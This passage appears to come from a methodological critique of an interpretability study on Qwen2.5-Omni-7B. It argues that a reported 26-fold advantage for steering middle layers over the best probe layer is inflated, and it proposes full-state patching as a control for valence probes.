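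Their headline comparison also exaggerates the difference between layers. They report that steering in the middle of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is 26 times as effective as steering at the best probe layer, but they steered four layers in the middle and only one at the probe's best. When steering one layer at a time, the effect was 0.15 at layer 18 and 0.02 at layer 27, a ratio of about seven, and the confidence interval for layer 18 just included zero. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so a change there can't influence later processing of the same token and can only work by directly favouring the right words.

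An intervention curve is most useful with a control that shows a null result is informative. Bianco and Shiller's unembedding direction was a partial control, because it showed that a change at layer 15 could reach the output. For valence, a better control would be to patch in the full state from a matched text. If the full state changes the choice but its component along the probe's direction doesn't, the model uses something in that state that the direction doesn't capture. If the full state has no effect, the information may not have reached that position, or the model may already have used it, and the next step is to patch other positions and layers.
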